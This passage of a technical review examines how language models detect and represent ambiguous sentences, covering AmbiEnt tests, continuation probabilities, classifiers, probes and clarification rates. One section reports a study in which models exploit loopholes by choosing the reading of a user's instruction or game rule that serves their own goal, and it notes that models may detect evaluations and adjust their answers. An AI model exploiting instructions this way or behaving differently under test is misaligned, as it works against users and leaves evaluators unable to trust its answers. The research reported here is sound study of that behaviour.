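Scoring below chance on all four statements is also less serious than it sounds, because a model that consistently follows a wrong rule never gets all four right, while a guesser sometimes does by luck. FLAN-T5 came close to following such a rule, treating every rewrite as the sentence's only meaning. LLaMA answered "true" to most statements of every kind. Either habit, followed without exception, would score 50% on average but never get all four statements right. *Trick or Neat* found a similar habit in Gemma, which nearly always answered yes when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous.

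Many of GPT-4's mistakes on "can only mean" aren't explained by a failure to find the sentence's other reading. A model can accept "may mean" by checking only the reading in the prompt, but it needs another reading to reject "can only mean". It also needs another reading to accept "does not necessarily mean", and GPT-4 got that right 68.8% of the time. So for more than half of the readings, GPT-4 accepted both that the sentence doesn't necessarily mean $d$ and that it can only mean $d$.

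The wording may partly explain the result, because "can only mean" often introduces a confident conclusion in everyday English, as in "A knock at this hour can only mean trouble." GPT-4 may have treated the phrase as an emphatic way to introduce a good paraphrase.

It may also have been unreliable with this kind of logic in general. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang tested 29 models on 20 patterns of inference with "if", "might" and "must". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that all of the models committed basic fallacies and that even GPT-4, the strongest, gave inconsistent answers. For example, it accepted modus tollens (inferring from "if A, then B" and "not B" that A is false) with "must" but rejected it with "might".

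A control could separate these explanations from a problem with ambiguity by using the same four statements about a ball drawn from a bag of red and blue balls. If a model accepts both "the ball can only be red" and "the ball can only be blue", its difficulty is with the statements.

Requiring a one-word answer may also have lowered the scores. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, when the models had to reply with a single word, they often favored one answer regardless of the sentence. In most cases their answers became more balanced when they reasoned first, but the task remained hard.

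People never judged these four statements. In the experiment on annotator disagreement, crowdworkers marked whether each rewrite was a possible interpretation, which corresponds to "may mean". They accepted 96.7% of the true readings, not much more than GPT-4's 91.6%. But the workers also saw distractors, which the true-or-false test didn't include. A model that accepted every sentence as a possible meaning would score 100% on both "may mean" and "cannot mean" in that test, so GPT-4's high scores there don't show that it can tell possible readings from impossible ones. There is no human figure for "can only mean", and people who saw one plausible rewrite at a time might also accept that statement quite often.

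### The continuation test

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. After an ambiguous sentence, continuations that fit any of its readings should be reasonably likely. For example, "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" could be followed by "She still hasn't come home" or by "We buried her this morning."

Liu and colleagues had each model generate 100 one-sentence continuations after each rewrite. They then calculated how much less probable those continuations were after the ambiguous original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution substitutes for another. Let $p_i(c)$ be the probability that the model gives to continuation $c$ after rewrite $i$, and let $q(c)$ be its probability after the ambiguous sentence. The divergence for rewrite $i$ is

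$$D_i = \sum_c p_i(c)\,\log\frac{p_i(c)}{q(c)} \approx \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\log\frac{p_i(c_j)}{q(c_j)}$$

where $c_1, \dots, c_{100}$ are the generated continuations. If a continuation is half as likely after the original as after the rewrite, it contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The divergence is zero if the original and the rewrite lead to exactly the same expectations.

A divergence has no natural pass mark, so they compared each true reading's divergence with that of a distractor, which they made by replacing a random noun in the ambiguous sentence with another from the same category, such as "library" for "school". If that wasn't possible, they tried changing a pronoun, and as a last resort they put in the word "corgi". A model passes the test for a sentence if the distractor's divergence is larger than that of every true reading.

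FLAN-T5 passed on 81.0% of sentences, GPT-3 on 75.7%, InstructGPT on 71.4% and LLaMA on 68.9%. Chance was 32.8%, about one in three, because most sentences have two readings and the distractor has to have the largest of three divergences. ChatGPT and GPT-4 weren't tested this way because OpenAI's interface for them didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

### Passing while nearly ignoring a reading

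These scores look much better than the true-or-false results, but the test is lenient. Suppose that after an ambiguous sentence, the model's expectations are a mixture of its expectations after each reading:

$$q(c) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(c), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The weight $w_i$ is how much the model relies on reading $i$. Suppose also that no continuation fits more than one reading. Then any continuation of reading $i$ has probability $w_i\,p_i(c)$ after the ambiguous sentence, and the ratio inside the logarithm is always $1/w_i$, so

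$$D_i = \sum_c p_i(c)\,\log\frac{1}{w_i} = -\log w_i$$

A reading with a weight of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.69, and one with a weight of 0.05 has a divergence of 3.0. If the readings share some continuations, the divergence is smaller, because the other readings add to the probability in the denominator.

Suppose the distractor's divergence is 5, which means that its continuations are typically about 150 times less likely after the original sentence. The model passes as long as each reading has a weight above $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, so it can pass while giving one of them almost no weight. If the distractor's divergence were 0.5 instead and the readings shared no continuations, no model could pass, because at least one of two readings must have a weight of 0.5 or less and so a divergence of at least 0.69.

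The test doesn't set correct weights for the readings, and they need not be equal. In the cat example, seven of nine crowdworkers chose the label that fits a worry and two chose the one that fits bad news. If a model's weights matched that split, the divergences would be about 0.25 and 1.5. Uneven weights like these aren't evidence that the model failed, but a weight of 1% for one reading would be hard to defend.

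The repeated translations in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* give a rough idea of how unevenly a model can weight readings. The base version of Qwen3-14B translated one phrase as "the cat that protects its owner" 4% of the time and as "protect the owner's cat" 86% of the time. If its continuations had similar weights and didn't overlap, the first reading would have a divergence of about 3 and could still pass.

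Training a model to follow instructions usually made the split between readings more extreme, and sometimes reversed it. For a phrase that can mean "all the sealed packages" or "completely sealed packages", base Qwen3-14B gave the first meaning 70% of the time and the second 24%, while the instruction-trained version gave the second 96% of the time. A model's story continuations might be more varied than its translations.

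A more basic problem is that a model can pass without distinguishing the readings. Suppose its continuations depend only on the topic, so that it assigns them the same probabilities after "I'm worried the cat was hit by a car" and "I'm sorry to share that the cat was hit by a car" as after the original sentence. Both divergences are then zero, and the model passes if a distractor that replaces "cat" with "horse" has a larger one. This may happen often, because AmbiEnt's rewrites usually change only a few words. To rule it out, researchers could check that the two rewrites lead to different continuations. They could also use distractors that keep the topic but change the meaning, such as "I'm relieved the cat was hit by a car."

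### Style and easy distractors

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the test's distractors are probably too easy, since changing a noun usually changes what is likely to come next. They also note that how easy a distractor is depends on the noun and its replacement.

Style also affects the scores. The rewrites are often stiffer and more formal than the originals, and a model tends to continue formal text formally. These continuations are then less likely after the casual original, even if they fit its meaning. This raises the divergence of the true readings, which makes the test harder and lowers scores. The distractor is affected less, because changing one noun keeps most of the original's style. Easy distractors have the opposite effect on scores, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

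*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) gives more reason to worry about style. It tested whether models understand how stress affects meaning. If Mary gave her teacher a book and nothing else, but also gave her friend a book, then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. For each of 282 such pairs, Pasternak compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences, and also asked the model directly which was better. When he replaced capitals and other familiar ways of marking stress with random symbols, accuracy fell on both measures, but proportionally more for probabilities, which reflect everything that makes a string unusual, not just the relevant difference that a direct question can focus on.

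### Why the rankings differ

FLAN-T5 did best on the continuation test, although crowdworkers had approved none of the readings it wrote. Liu and colleagues conclude that the results depend heavily on how a test defines competence with ambiguity.

The rankings are weak evidence of this. GPT-4 led the other two tests but wasn't included in the continuation test. The four models tested on all three had true-or-false averages between 49.6% and 57.8%, so their order on that test means little. Their prompts for the continuation test also differed, beginning with "Write a story" for models trained to follow instructions and with an opening quotation mark for the others. Each model also generated its own continuations, so a model that wrote bland sentences faced a different test from one that wrote specific ones.

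Still, there are good reasons to expect a model's probabilities and its answers to questions to give different results. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared measuring probabilities with asking the model questions. To test grammar, for example, a researcher can check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, or can ask the model which is better. Asking also requires the model to understand the question and answer in the right form. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) argues that these extra demands can hide the abilities of smaller models.

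Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on about 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the researchers compared the probabilities they assigned to the sentences, while larger models did better when asked to judge the sentences. Both methods gave high accuracy, but their answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance agreement) of about 0.25.

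Song and colleagues also checked whether a model's answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model. They found no evidence of this, which suggests that the answers aren't reports of the model's own probabilities. If the same is true of ambiguity, GPT-4's answer to "This may mean" is weak evidence of how much weight it gives that reading when it continues a story.

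Pasternak suggests that the two methods may test different but equally real abilities, roughly like speaking and understanding in people. All 17 models he tested did better than chance when tested through probabilities. The smaller ones did poorly when asked directly, but some larger ones, particularly in the Gemma 4 family, did much better when choosing between two sentences than they did on probabilities. Choosing between two sentences also generally worked better than answering yes or no about one at a time. A revised true-or-false test could therefore ask a model to choose between "This can only mean $d$" and "This can mean $d$ or something else".

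The pattern for smaller models fits FLAN-T5, the smallest model that Liu and colleagues tested. FLAN-T5 may have learned more about ambiguous sentences than it could express in its answers. But none of these studies of grammar and stress tested whether a model keeps several readings open. The continuation test is so lenient that a model sensitive only to topic could do well on it, which would explain FLAN-T5's 81.0% at least as easily.

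### The "curse of ambiguity"

*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) found a more general difficulty with learning probabilities. The paper uses "ambiguity" to mean that many different next words are plausible, and notes that this goes beyond the linguistic sense. "The cat sat on the" has only one obvious reading, but it is ambiguous in the paper's sense because "mat", "floor" and "couch" could all come next.

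Their main claim is that the more words a distribution covers, the harder it is to learn accurately. In their simplest case, $k$ next words are equally likely and all others are impossible. They analyse the final layer of a model, which turns an internal representation of the text into probabilities. If that representation has $h$ numbers and the vocabulary has $d$ words, the number of contexts the layer can store is roughly proportional to

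$$\frac{hd}{k}$$

so spreading the probability over ten words instead of one takes about ten times the capacity. Training is also noisier, because each training text shows only one of the possible next words. In the same simple case, this noise leaves an extra KL divergence of about $(k-1)/4k$, which is zero when only one word can follow and approaches 0.25 as $k$ grows.

Zucchet and colleagues tested this on a small model trained on artificial text with known probabilities. Among contexts that appeared equally often, those with more possible next words had larger errors. The true probabilities are unknown for natural text, so they used a 13-billion-parameter model's predictions as a stand-in and compared a 1-billion-parameter model's predictions with them. The pattern was similar, though they acknowledge that the larger model is far from the true distribution.

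Linguistic ambiguity contributes only modestly to ambiguity in this sense. If a sentence has two equally likely readings, each with ten possible next words and none in common, it has 20 possible next words. A sentence with one reading but 40 possible next words is harder to learn on this account.

The errors also go in the wrong direction to explain missing readings. In the artificial text, the small model's predictions were too spread out because it gave too much probability to words that should never have appeared. A model that always translates an ambiguous phrase the same way makes predictions that are too concentrated. The paper may still help explain why a model's weights for different readings are inaccurate, since those weights are a fine detail of a distribution over many continuations. Larger models reduce the problem but, according to Zucchet and colleagues, don't eliminate it.

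### When a goal rewards a second reading

Another way to test recognition is to give a model a reason to look for a second reading. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gave models a goal and an ambiguous instruction or rule whose less obvious reading served that goal better.

In one scenario, a user asks for "some" of a model's objects, such as gold rings, while the model's goal is to keep as many as possible. In a separate multiple-choice question, the researchers asked whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Eleven of the 14 models always chose "more than one", and the exceptions were among the smaller models. This shows that models can identify the likely meaning of "some", but not that they recognise it could also mean one. However, in a printed example of its reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B described "some" as ambiguous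 and considered the smallest number it could refer to.

A rule in a card game is a clearer case of two readings. It gives a player 10 points, instead of 90, if a card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'". The player's card is heart-shaped with a black background and the letter H. The card earns 10 points if the rule means "(diamond-shaped and white) or H", and 90 if it means "diamond-shaped and (white or H)".

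In the example Choi and colleagues print, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first applied only the 10-point reading. It then wrote in its reasoning that the goal was to earn as many points as possible, considered whether another valid interpretation existed, and listed both groupings. The researchers warn that the stated reasoning may not faithfully describe what led to the final answer. But the model did produce both readings, which is evidence that it recognized them, whatever caused its choice.

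Choi and colleagues also checked that models could apply such rules when both groupings gave the same result. Accuracy ranged from 79% for the smallest model to 99.7% for GPT-4o, so the larger models rarely misapplied a clear rule. To check whether models always favored one grouping, the researchers paired each ambiguous problem with one in which the payoffs were reversed. A model that always grouped the words the same way would choose the better payoff in only half of these problems. The stronger models chose it more often, which suggests they could read the rules both ways, though none did so consistently.

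These results are more encouraging than GPT-4's true-or-false scores, but the models are newer and could reason before answering. The rules also used a simple, repeated pattern of "and" and "or", while AmbiEnt's sentences are more varied and many depend on implicatures. Choi and colleagues add that direct questions may produce different results because strong models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated and adjust their answers. A fair test of how much the goal matters would use the same models and sentences with and without a goal.

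Without a hint or an incentive, even newer models often settle on one meaning. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two open models ambiguous requests from a simulated user without mentioning the ambiguity. The models could ask questions for up to ten turns, but they tended to attempt an answer in the first turn and often made incorrect assumptions. Answering first and accepting corrections can be sensible, so these mistakes don't show that the models would have failed to recognise the intended meaning if the user had pointed it out.

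## Detecting ambiguity without being shown the readings

The earlier tests used only sentences that linguists had already marked as ambiguous. A writing aid has to work without those marks, because its users want to know whether a sentence is ambiguous. On AmbiEnt, the equivalent task is to take any pair, ambiguous or not, and predict either its label set or whether it is ambiguous. Jayaweera and Dorr make detecting ambiguity the first step of their proposed system.

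Detecting ambiguity is easier than writing out the readings, since a program can flag a sentence as ambiguous without listing its meanings. But about two-thirds of AmbiEnt's pairs are unambiguous, and flagging one of these also counts as an error.

### Classifiers for label sets

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested six classifiers of four kinds, all made by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on existing NLI data. They trained each one with five random seeds and averaged the scores.

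- A regression model predicts one number between 0 and 1, the probability that the hypothesis is true. Its training data, Uncertain NLI, has human ratings of that probability.
- A distribution model predicts how annotators' votes would split. One learned from AmbiNLI, which combines several existing sources of human judgements. The other learned from SNLI and MNLI pairs that another model had relabelled with probabilities.
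- A multilabel model makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label. One learned from MNLI and ChaosNLI pairs, where a label counted if at least 20% of annotators chose it. The other learned from WANLI, which records two people's labels for each pair.
- A set classifier chooses directly among the seven possible label sets. It also learned from WANLI.

The first three kinds need a rule for turning numbers into labels, which Liu and colleagues tuned on AmbiEnt's 100 development pairs. For the regression model, each label has a range, and the model predicts every label whose range includes its output. The median ranges were 0.69 to 1 for entailment, 0.01 to 1 for neutral and 0.03 to 0.71 for contradiction. With these ranges, an output of 0.9 means {entailment, neutral} and 0.5 means {neutral, contradiction}. The model could never predict entailment alone, because the neutral range includes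 the whole entailment range.

A single number also represents ambiguity poorly. A hypothesis might get 0.5 because it is true on one reading and false on another, or because it predicts the result of a coin toss.

### Exact match, macro F1 and group exact match

Exact match is the share of pairs for which a model predicts the whole label set correctly. If $L_i$ is the correct set for pair $i$ and $\hat L_i$ is the predicted set, then for $n$ pairs

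$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat L_i = L_i\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the sets are equal and 0 otherwise.

Macro F1 gives partial credit. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question, calculates an F1 score for that label over all pairs, and averages the three scores. Suppose a model makes these predictions on three familiar pairs:

| Pair | Correct set | Predicted set |
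|---|---|---|
| The cat and the car | {neutral, contradiction} | {neutral, contradiction} |
| John and Anna | {neutral, contradiction} | {contradiction} |
| The bakery that closed at noon, and buying bread at three | {entailment} | {entailment, neutral} |

Only the first prediction is completely correct, so exact match is 33%. The model made no mistakes about entailment or contradiction, so F1 is 1 for each. It predicted neutral for two pairs and was right about one, and it missed neutral on the John and Anna pair, so F1 for neutral is 0.5. Macro F1 is the average of the three, or 83%.

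Group exact match also requires the correct label for every disambiguating rewrite. For the cat pair, the model would have to predict {neutral} for the "I'm worried" version and {contradiction} for the "I'm sorry to share that" version. If it predicted both labels for either rewrite, the pair would fail. Unambiguous pairs have no rewrites, so presumably they count as correct whenever the prediction for the original pair is correct.

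### Results and simple baselines

The table gives the 2023 results in percentages.

| Kind of model | Training data | Exact match | Macro F1 | Group exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Uncertain NLI | 24.5 | 62.2 | 4.7 |
| Distribution | AmbiNLI | 21.0 | 63.8 | 10.1 |
| Distribution | Relabelled SNLI and MNLI | 24.3 | 68.0 | 4.7 |
| Multilabel | MNLI and ChaosNLI | 15.8 | 63.2 | 0.9 |
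| Multilabel | WANLI | 35.1 | 72.5 | 19.1 |
| Set classifier | WANLI | 43.6 | 70.7 | 37.8 |

Liu and colleagues compare the best exact match, 43.6%, with the 14.3% expected from picking one of the seven sets at random. Always guessing the most common set is a harder baseline. Since 64.8% of pairs have a single label, the most common of the three single labels must cover at least 21.6% of the dataset, and probably more. Two of the classifiers score below 21.6%, and two others score less than three points above it.

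The same constant guess would also score at least 21.6% on group exact match, if unambiguous pairs count as described. Only the set classifier scores higher.

Macro F1 has a high baseline too. A model that predicted all three labels for every pair would score about 62% if the labels were equally common, because it would never miss a label and nearly half of its predictions would be correct. The regression model's 62.2% is therefore no evidence of skill. The best score, 72.5%, is only about ten points above this baseline.

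A model that predicted only one label per pair could reach 64.8% exact match by getting every unambiguous pair right, without detecting any ambiguity. So we can't tell from the set classifier's 43.6% how well it detects ambiguity. Separate scores for ambiguous and unambiguous pairs would show this, but Liu and colleagues don't report them.

The table implies bounds on those scores. Every unambiguous pair that a model gets right counts towards both exact match and group exact match, so any difference between the two must come from ambiguous pairs. For the multilabel WANLI model, the difference is 16 points. That model must therefore have predicted the correct set for at least 45% of ambiguous pairs and no more than about 29% of unambiguous ones. The set classifier must have done so for at least 16% of ambiguous pairs and at most 58% of unambiguous ones.

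The multilabel model probably predicts too many labels. Liu and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1, and the median threshold corresponds to a probability of about 12%, so even labels with quite low probabilities are included. This helps on ambiguous pairs but causes many false alarms, which matters when Liu and colleagues later apply the model to political claims. The set classifier doesn't need a threshold, which may be why it does so much better on group exact match.

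### A fairer human comparison

Liu and colleagues call 43.6% "considerably short of 89.7%", the rate at which crowdworkers agreed with AmbiEnt. But the crowdworkers saw the readings, while the classifiers had to decide whether a pair was ambiguous and choose among seven sets of labels.

A better human figure would come from people who see only the original pair and select every label that fits. Liu and colleagues don't report how often two such people chose the same set of labels, but the agreement among AmbiEnt's reviewers allows a rough estimate. If each label belonged in half of the sets, the reviewers' kappa scores would mean that two of them agreed about entailment 82% of the time, contradiction 81% and neutral 72%. They could then have chosen identical sets at most 72% of the time, or about 48% if their disagreements about the three labels were independent.

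The true figure is probably in between, since someone who leaves out one label will often put another in its place. The set classifier's 43.6% is still low by this standard, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with 89.7% suggests. A perfect score also isn't a realistic goal, because experts who know the guidelines well would often disagree with the dataset.

### Whether WANLI gave its models an advantage

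The two best classifiers were both trained on WANLI, the source of most of AmbiEnt. They had therefore seen very similar sentences, often with labels from two workers who disagreed. They could have learned that a statement about the past followed by a claim about the present usually gets two labels, without learning anything general about ambiguity.

AmbiEnt's selection filter has the opposite effect. At the filter's low threshold, the WANLI model behind it would classify every generated pair as ambiguous, including the unambiguous ones. The multilabel WANLI model in the table has a higher threshold, but it is similar, so many of the same pairs are probably difficult for it too.

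A simpler explanation for WANLI's advantage could also be its size. It has over 100,000 pairs with two labels each, far more than the MNLI and ChaosNLI data used to train the weakest classifier. Liu and colleagues didn't separate the effects of size, style and labelling. One way to do so would be to train the same kind of classifier on equally large samples from different sources and test it on ambiguous pairs unrelated to WANLI. AmbiEnt's 142 curated pairs could serve as an initial test set, though a few of them also come from WANLI.

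The comparison between the two WANLI models is safer because they share their training data. Predicting a whole set instead of three separate labels raised exact match by 8.5 points. But each WANLI pair has only two labels, so the set classifier had no training examples with all three and could hardly learn to predict that set.

### Asking a chat model

In 2025, Shore and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B by prompting them with 62 ambiguous AmbiEnt items and a disambiguated partner for each. They counted how many ambiguous items each model flagged and how often it gave the right NLI label for the disambiguated ones.

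Two prompts come from work on pronouns. In the pronoun version, the "Ask" prompt tells the model to answer the question, or to reply "Ambiguous" if it finds the question ambiguous. The "Stop" prompt tells the model to consider whether there is enough context to answer confidently, and to reply "Ambiguous" if there isn't.

| Model | Prompt | Ambiguous items flagged | Disambiguated items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
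| Llama 3.1 70B | Ask | 0 of 62 | 42 of 62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stop | 1 of 62 | 44 of 62 |
| GPT-4o | Ask | 0 of 62 | 46 of 62 |
| GPT-4o | Stop | 13 of 62 | 43 of 62 |

The models mostly answered as if this were ordinary NLI. Their detection rates were very low, even allowing for the small sample. GPT-4o's 21% with the "Stop" prompt could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33% on a larger one.

One possible reason is that the question was about the premise. In about a quarter of AmbiEnt's ambiguous pairs, only the hypothesis is ambiguous. If the sample had the same proportion, about 16 of the 62 items would have had an unambiguous premise, and a model would have been right not to flag them. It should still have flagged the other 46 or so.

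The label "neutral" could be a bigger problem. It already means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true, so a model that detects two readings can choose neutral instead of "Ambiguous". This would be especially likely with the "Stop" prompt, because a lack of context can itself be a reason to answer neutral with confidence. Some crowdworkers seem to have chosen neutral in this way for the sentence about next December's wedding, although it fits neither reading.

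Shore and colleagues don't print the exact wording of their AmbiEnt prompts or discuss whether a model might answer "neutral" to mean "unclear". This would be easy to check with pairs labelled {entailment, contradiction}. Neutral is wrong on both readings of such a pair, so a model that often chose it for these pairs, but not for their disambiguated versions, would probably be using it to mean "unclear". On most other ambiguous pairs, neutral is correct for one reading, so the answer alone can't show why the model chose it.

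The models may also have used a narrower definition of ambiguity than AmbiEnt's. Nearly half of AmbiEnt's ambiguous pairs are pragmatic, and many linguists would agree with a model that calls "Patrick did not manage to leave" unambiguous. This can't explain why Llama and GPT-4o flagged nothing with the "Ask" prompt, unless the sample had almost no lexical or syntactic cases.

### Pronouns and false alarms

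GPT-4o flagged ambiguity in Shore and colleagues' main experiment, which tested pronouns in 1,930 sentences. In "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him", "him" could refer to either man. In "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", "he" more naturally refers to Matthew, since Joshua would already know whom he had rewarded. The models had to say who was bored in the first sentence and who rewarded the client in the second.

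The "Basic" prompt in the table contains only the sentence and the question. "Wait" asks whether the context can resolve the ambiguity, "Doubt" asks whether the model has any doubt, and "Step by step" tells it to consider each person in turn. "Found" is the percentage of ambiguous sentences that the model flagged, and "right" is its accuracy on the clear sentences. The researchers tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, with only two prompts.

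| Prompt | GPT-4o found | GPT-4o right | Llama found | Llama right | o3 found | o3 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 22.9 | 87.7 | 3.7 | 90.3 | | |
| Ask | 83.4 | 41.9 | 5.5 | 86.2 | 73.2 | 41.6 |
| Stop | 89.7 | 37.3 | 44.4 | 61.5 | 84.5 | 36.0 |
| Wait | 99.6 | 5.2 | 24.9 | 63.8 | | |
| Doubt | 79.9 | 35.5 | 3.5 | 85.4 | | |
| Step by step | 93.3 | 17.1 | 75.2 | 42.9 | | |

Every prompt that mentioned ambiguity or doubt made GPT-4o flag far more of the ambiguous sentences and get far fewer of the clear ones right. Llama showed a similar but less regular pattern. There is no basic-prompt result for o3, so we can't tell how much its accuracy fell, but it was low with both prompts and lower with the one under which o3 found more ambiguity.

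GPT-4o almost always agreed that the sentence was ambiguous when given the "Wait" prompt. This may be because the prompt refers to "the ambiguity here", which presupposes ambiguity.

Shore and colleagues conclude that models can resolve pronouns and can detect ambiguity, but can't do both at once. Any detector has a trade-off of this kind, since a lower threshold catches more true cases and causes more false alarms. What matters is whether the model flags ambiguous sentences more often than clear ones. Let $D$ be the share of ambiguous sentences it flags, $F$ the share of clear sentences it flags, and $C$ the share of clear sentences it gets right. A flagged clear sentence can't also be right, so $F \le 1 - C$ and

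$$D - F \;\ge\; D + C - 1$$

With the "Stop" prompt, GPT-4o's $D$ is 0.897 and its $C$ is 0.373, so it flagged ambiguous sentences at least 27 percentage points more often than clear ones. With "Wait", this lower bound is only about 5 points. So GPT-4o could partly distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones, and some prompts elicited this ability much better than others.

People seem to do much better, detecting 78.5% of the ambiguous sentences and getting 76.8% of the clear ones right. But they could answer "probably Matthew", while the models had to choose between a name and "Ambiguous". The scoring counts "probably Matthew" as correct on a clear sentence and as detection on an ambiguous one, so someone who always answered "probably" and named the more natural person would get full marks on both. If only "definitely Matthew" counts as right on a clear sentence, human accuracy drops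 to 50.9%, and people flag ambiguous sentences at least 29 points more often than clear ones, close to GPT-4o's 27.

Shore and colleagues acknowledge that even the clear sentences only favour one person, and that more context could change the answer. For example, Matthew might be telling Joshua about something Joshua did while drunk. A model that calls this sentence ambiguous is overcautious rather than plainly wrong.

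When given the same five answer options as people, GPT-4o correctly classified 52% of clear sentences with men's names and 35% of those with women's names. For Llama, the figures were 48% and 29%. Human accuracy differed by less than four points between the two groups, so the models' answers partly depended on the gender of the names, which is irrelevant to whether a sentence is ambiguous.

The pronoun results also make it seem less likely that the AmbiEnt results reflect a general inability to detect ambiguity. With the "Ask" prompt, GPT-4o flagged 83% of ambiguous pronouns and none of AmbiEnt's ambiguous items. The answer format may explain part of this difference. A question about who was bored has no equivalent of "neutral", so a model can avoid guessing only by saying that the sentence is ambiguous. The two datasets also contain different kinds of ambiguity, which may contribute to the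 difference.

### Yes-or-no questions and probes

*Trick or Neat* asked four small open models whether a sentence was ambiguous, without also giving them an NLI task. Its dataset, AmbAdv, starts from 40 ambiguous items, including sentences such as "She fed her cat food" and sound-alike pairs such as "whale meat again" and "we'll meet again". The researchers changed the word order or swapped a word for a synonym, a random word or a rhyme, producing 1,529 items, of which they labelled 671 ambiguous. The idea is that a model which has only memorised famous examples should fail when a small change removes the ambiguity.

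About half of the items based on syntactic ambiguity are still ambiguous after the changes. Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Llama 3 averaged between 36% and 46% on these items over eight prompts, worse than guessing. Gemma averaged 52.5%, but only because it nearly always output yes.

The researchers also tried AmbiEnt's premises on their own, and the averages look better:

| Strategy or model | Accuracy on AmbiEnt premises |
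|---|---|
| Always answer no | about 74% |
| Mistral | 70.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 69.3% |
| Llama 3 | 63.6% |
| Gemma | 29.9% |
| Always answer yes | about 26% |

About 26% of AmbiEnt's premises count as ambiguous, so always answering "ambiguous" would be right about 26% of the time, and always answering "unambiguous" about 74%. No model reached 74% accuracy with any of the eight prompts. Accuracy is therefore not very informative here, and separate figures for ambiguous and unambiguous premises would be more useful.

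AmbiEnt's definition also causes a problem for this test, because it can count a premise as ambiguous with one hypothesis and not with another. The models never saw the hypotheses, so even an ideal detector would not get a perfect score.

*Trick or Neat* reports that the models were fairly consistent across prompts, except for Llama 3 on AmbiEnt. Llama 3 had an accuracy of 72.9% when asked whether the sentence was ambiguous and 52.4% when asked whether the sentence could be interpreted in more than one way. The second question is arguably broader, since almost any sentence could be interpreted in another way with enough effort.

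The researchers then looked for signs of ambiguity inside Llama 3 and Gemma using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations instead of its answers. They trained each probe on 80% of a set of 142 variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope" and tested it on the rest. Probes that used the activations at the last noun or the final punctuation mark were at least 90% accurate from the fifth layer on. At the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, accuracy was 85% to 90% from the twelfth layer on.

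*Trick or Neat* concludes that the models have information about ambiguity but fail to use it in their answers. But the probes may have learned something specific to this sentence. Whether a variant is ambiguous depends largely on whether its last noun names something people see with, such as binoculars, or another object, such as a dress. A probe could reach high accuracy by separating optical instruments from other objects, which would not help it detect the ambiguity in "She fed her cat food".

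Probes on the first layer, before the model has combined information from different words, couldn't detect the ambiguity. This suggests that the noun's identity alone wasn't enough to detect it, at least in a form a simple probe could use. But in its next few layers, a model may work out that binoculars are for seeing without representing that the sentence has two readings. A better test would train a probe on the telescope variants and try it on an unrelated ambiguity.

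The comparison with prompting also favours the probes, because each probe learned from more than a hundred labelled variants of the same sentence, while the prompted models saw none. If the models did much better after seeing a few dozen labelled variants in the prompt, the gap between their internal information and their answers would shrink.

### Recognising ambiguity but not mentioning it

A user who doesn't suspect an ambiguity won't ask about one. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared what models said when asked about ambiguity with what they did when asked only the question. They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. The newest GPT model was GPT-4.1, so these results don't describe the latest systems.

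Most models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but the models hardly ever requested clarification when asked to answer them. GPT-4.1 flagged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions as a judge and asked for clarification on 0.3% when answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest clarification rate, 4.9%, but it asked slightly more often when the question was unambiguous.

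Su and Cardie describe this as a gap between recognising ambiguity and acting on it. The gap is real, but the models were also poor at recognising ambiguity. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions, but also 62% of the unambiguous ones. Every model's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of question, was between 51% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%. A model this inaccurate would annoy users if it asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous.

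The measure of behaviour also misses some ways of showing ambiguity. A model asked who played Annie could name the actresses in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions, which would be more helpful than asking which one the user meant. Su and Cardie's categories would count this as a direct answer. They used GPT-5 nano to sort the responses, and it didn't always follow its instructions. It marked 99.5% of GPT-4.1's responses to unambiguous questions as containing an answer, and none as containing a refusal or a request for clarification. The share marked as only an answer should therefore also have been 99.5%, but it was 93.4%.

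Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made most of them even less likely to ask for clarification. GPT-4o also judged fewer questions ambiguous when it had the passages. It flagged 62% of the ambiguous questions, down from 80%, and its accuracy on unambiguous ones rose from 38% to 64%. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, and don't check whether the passages support several answers.

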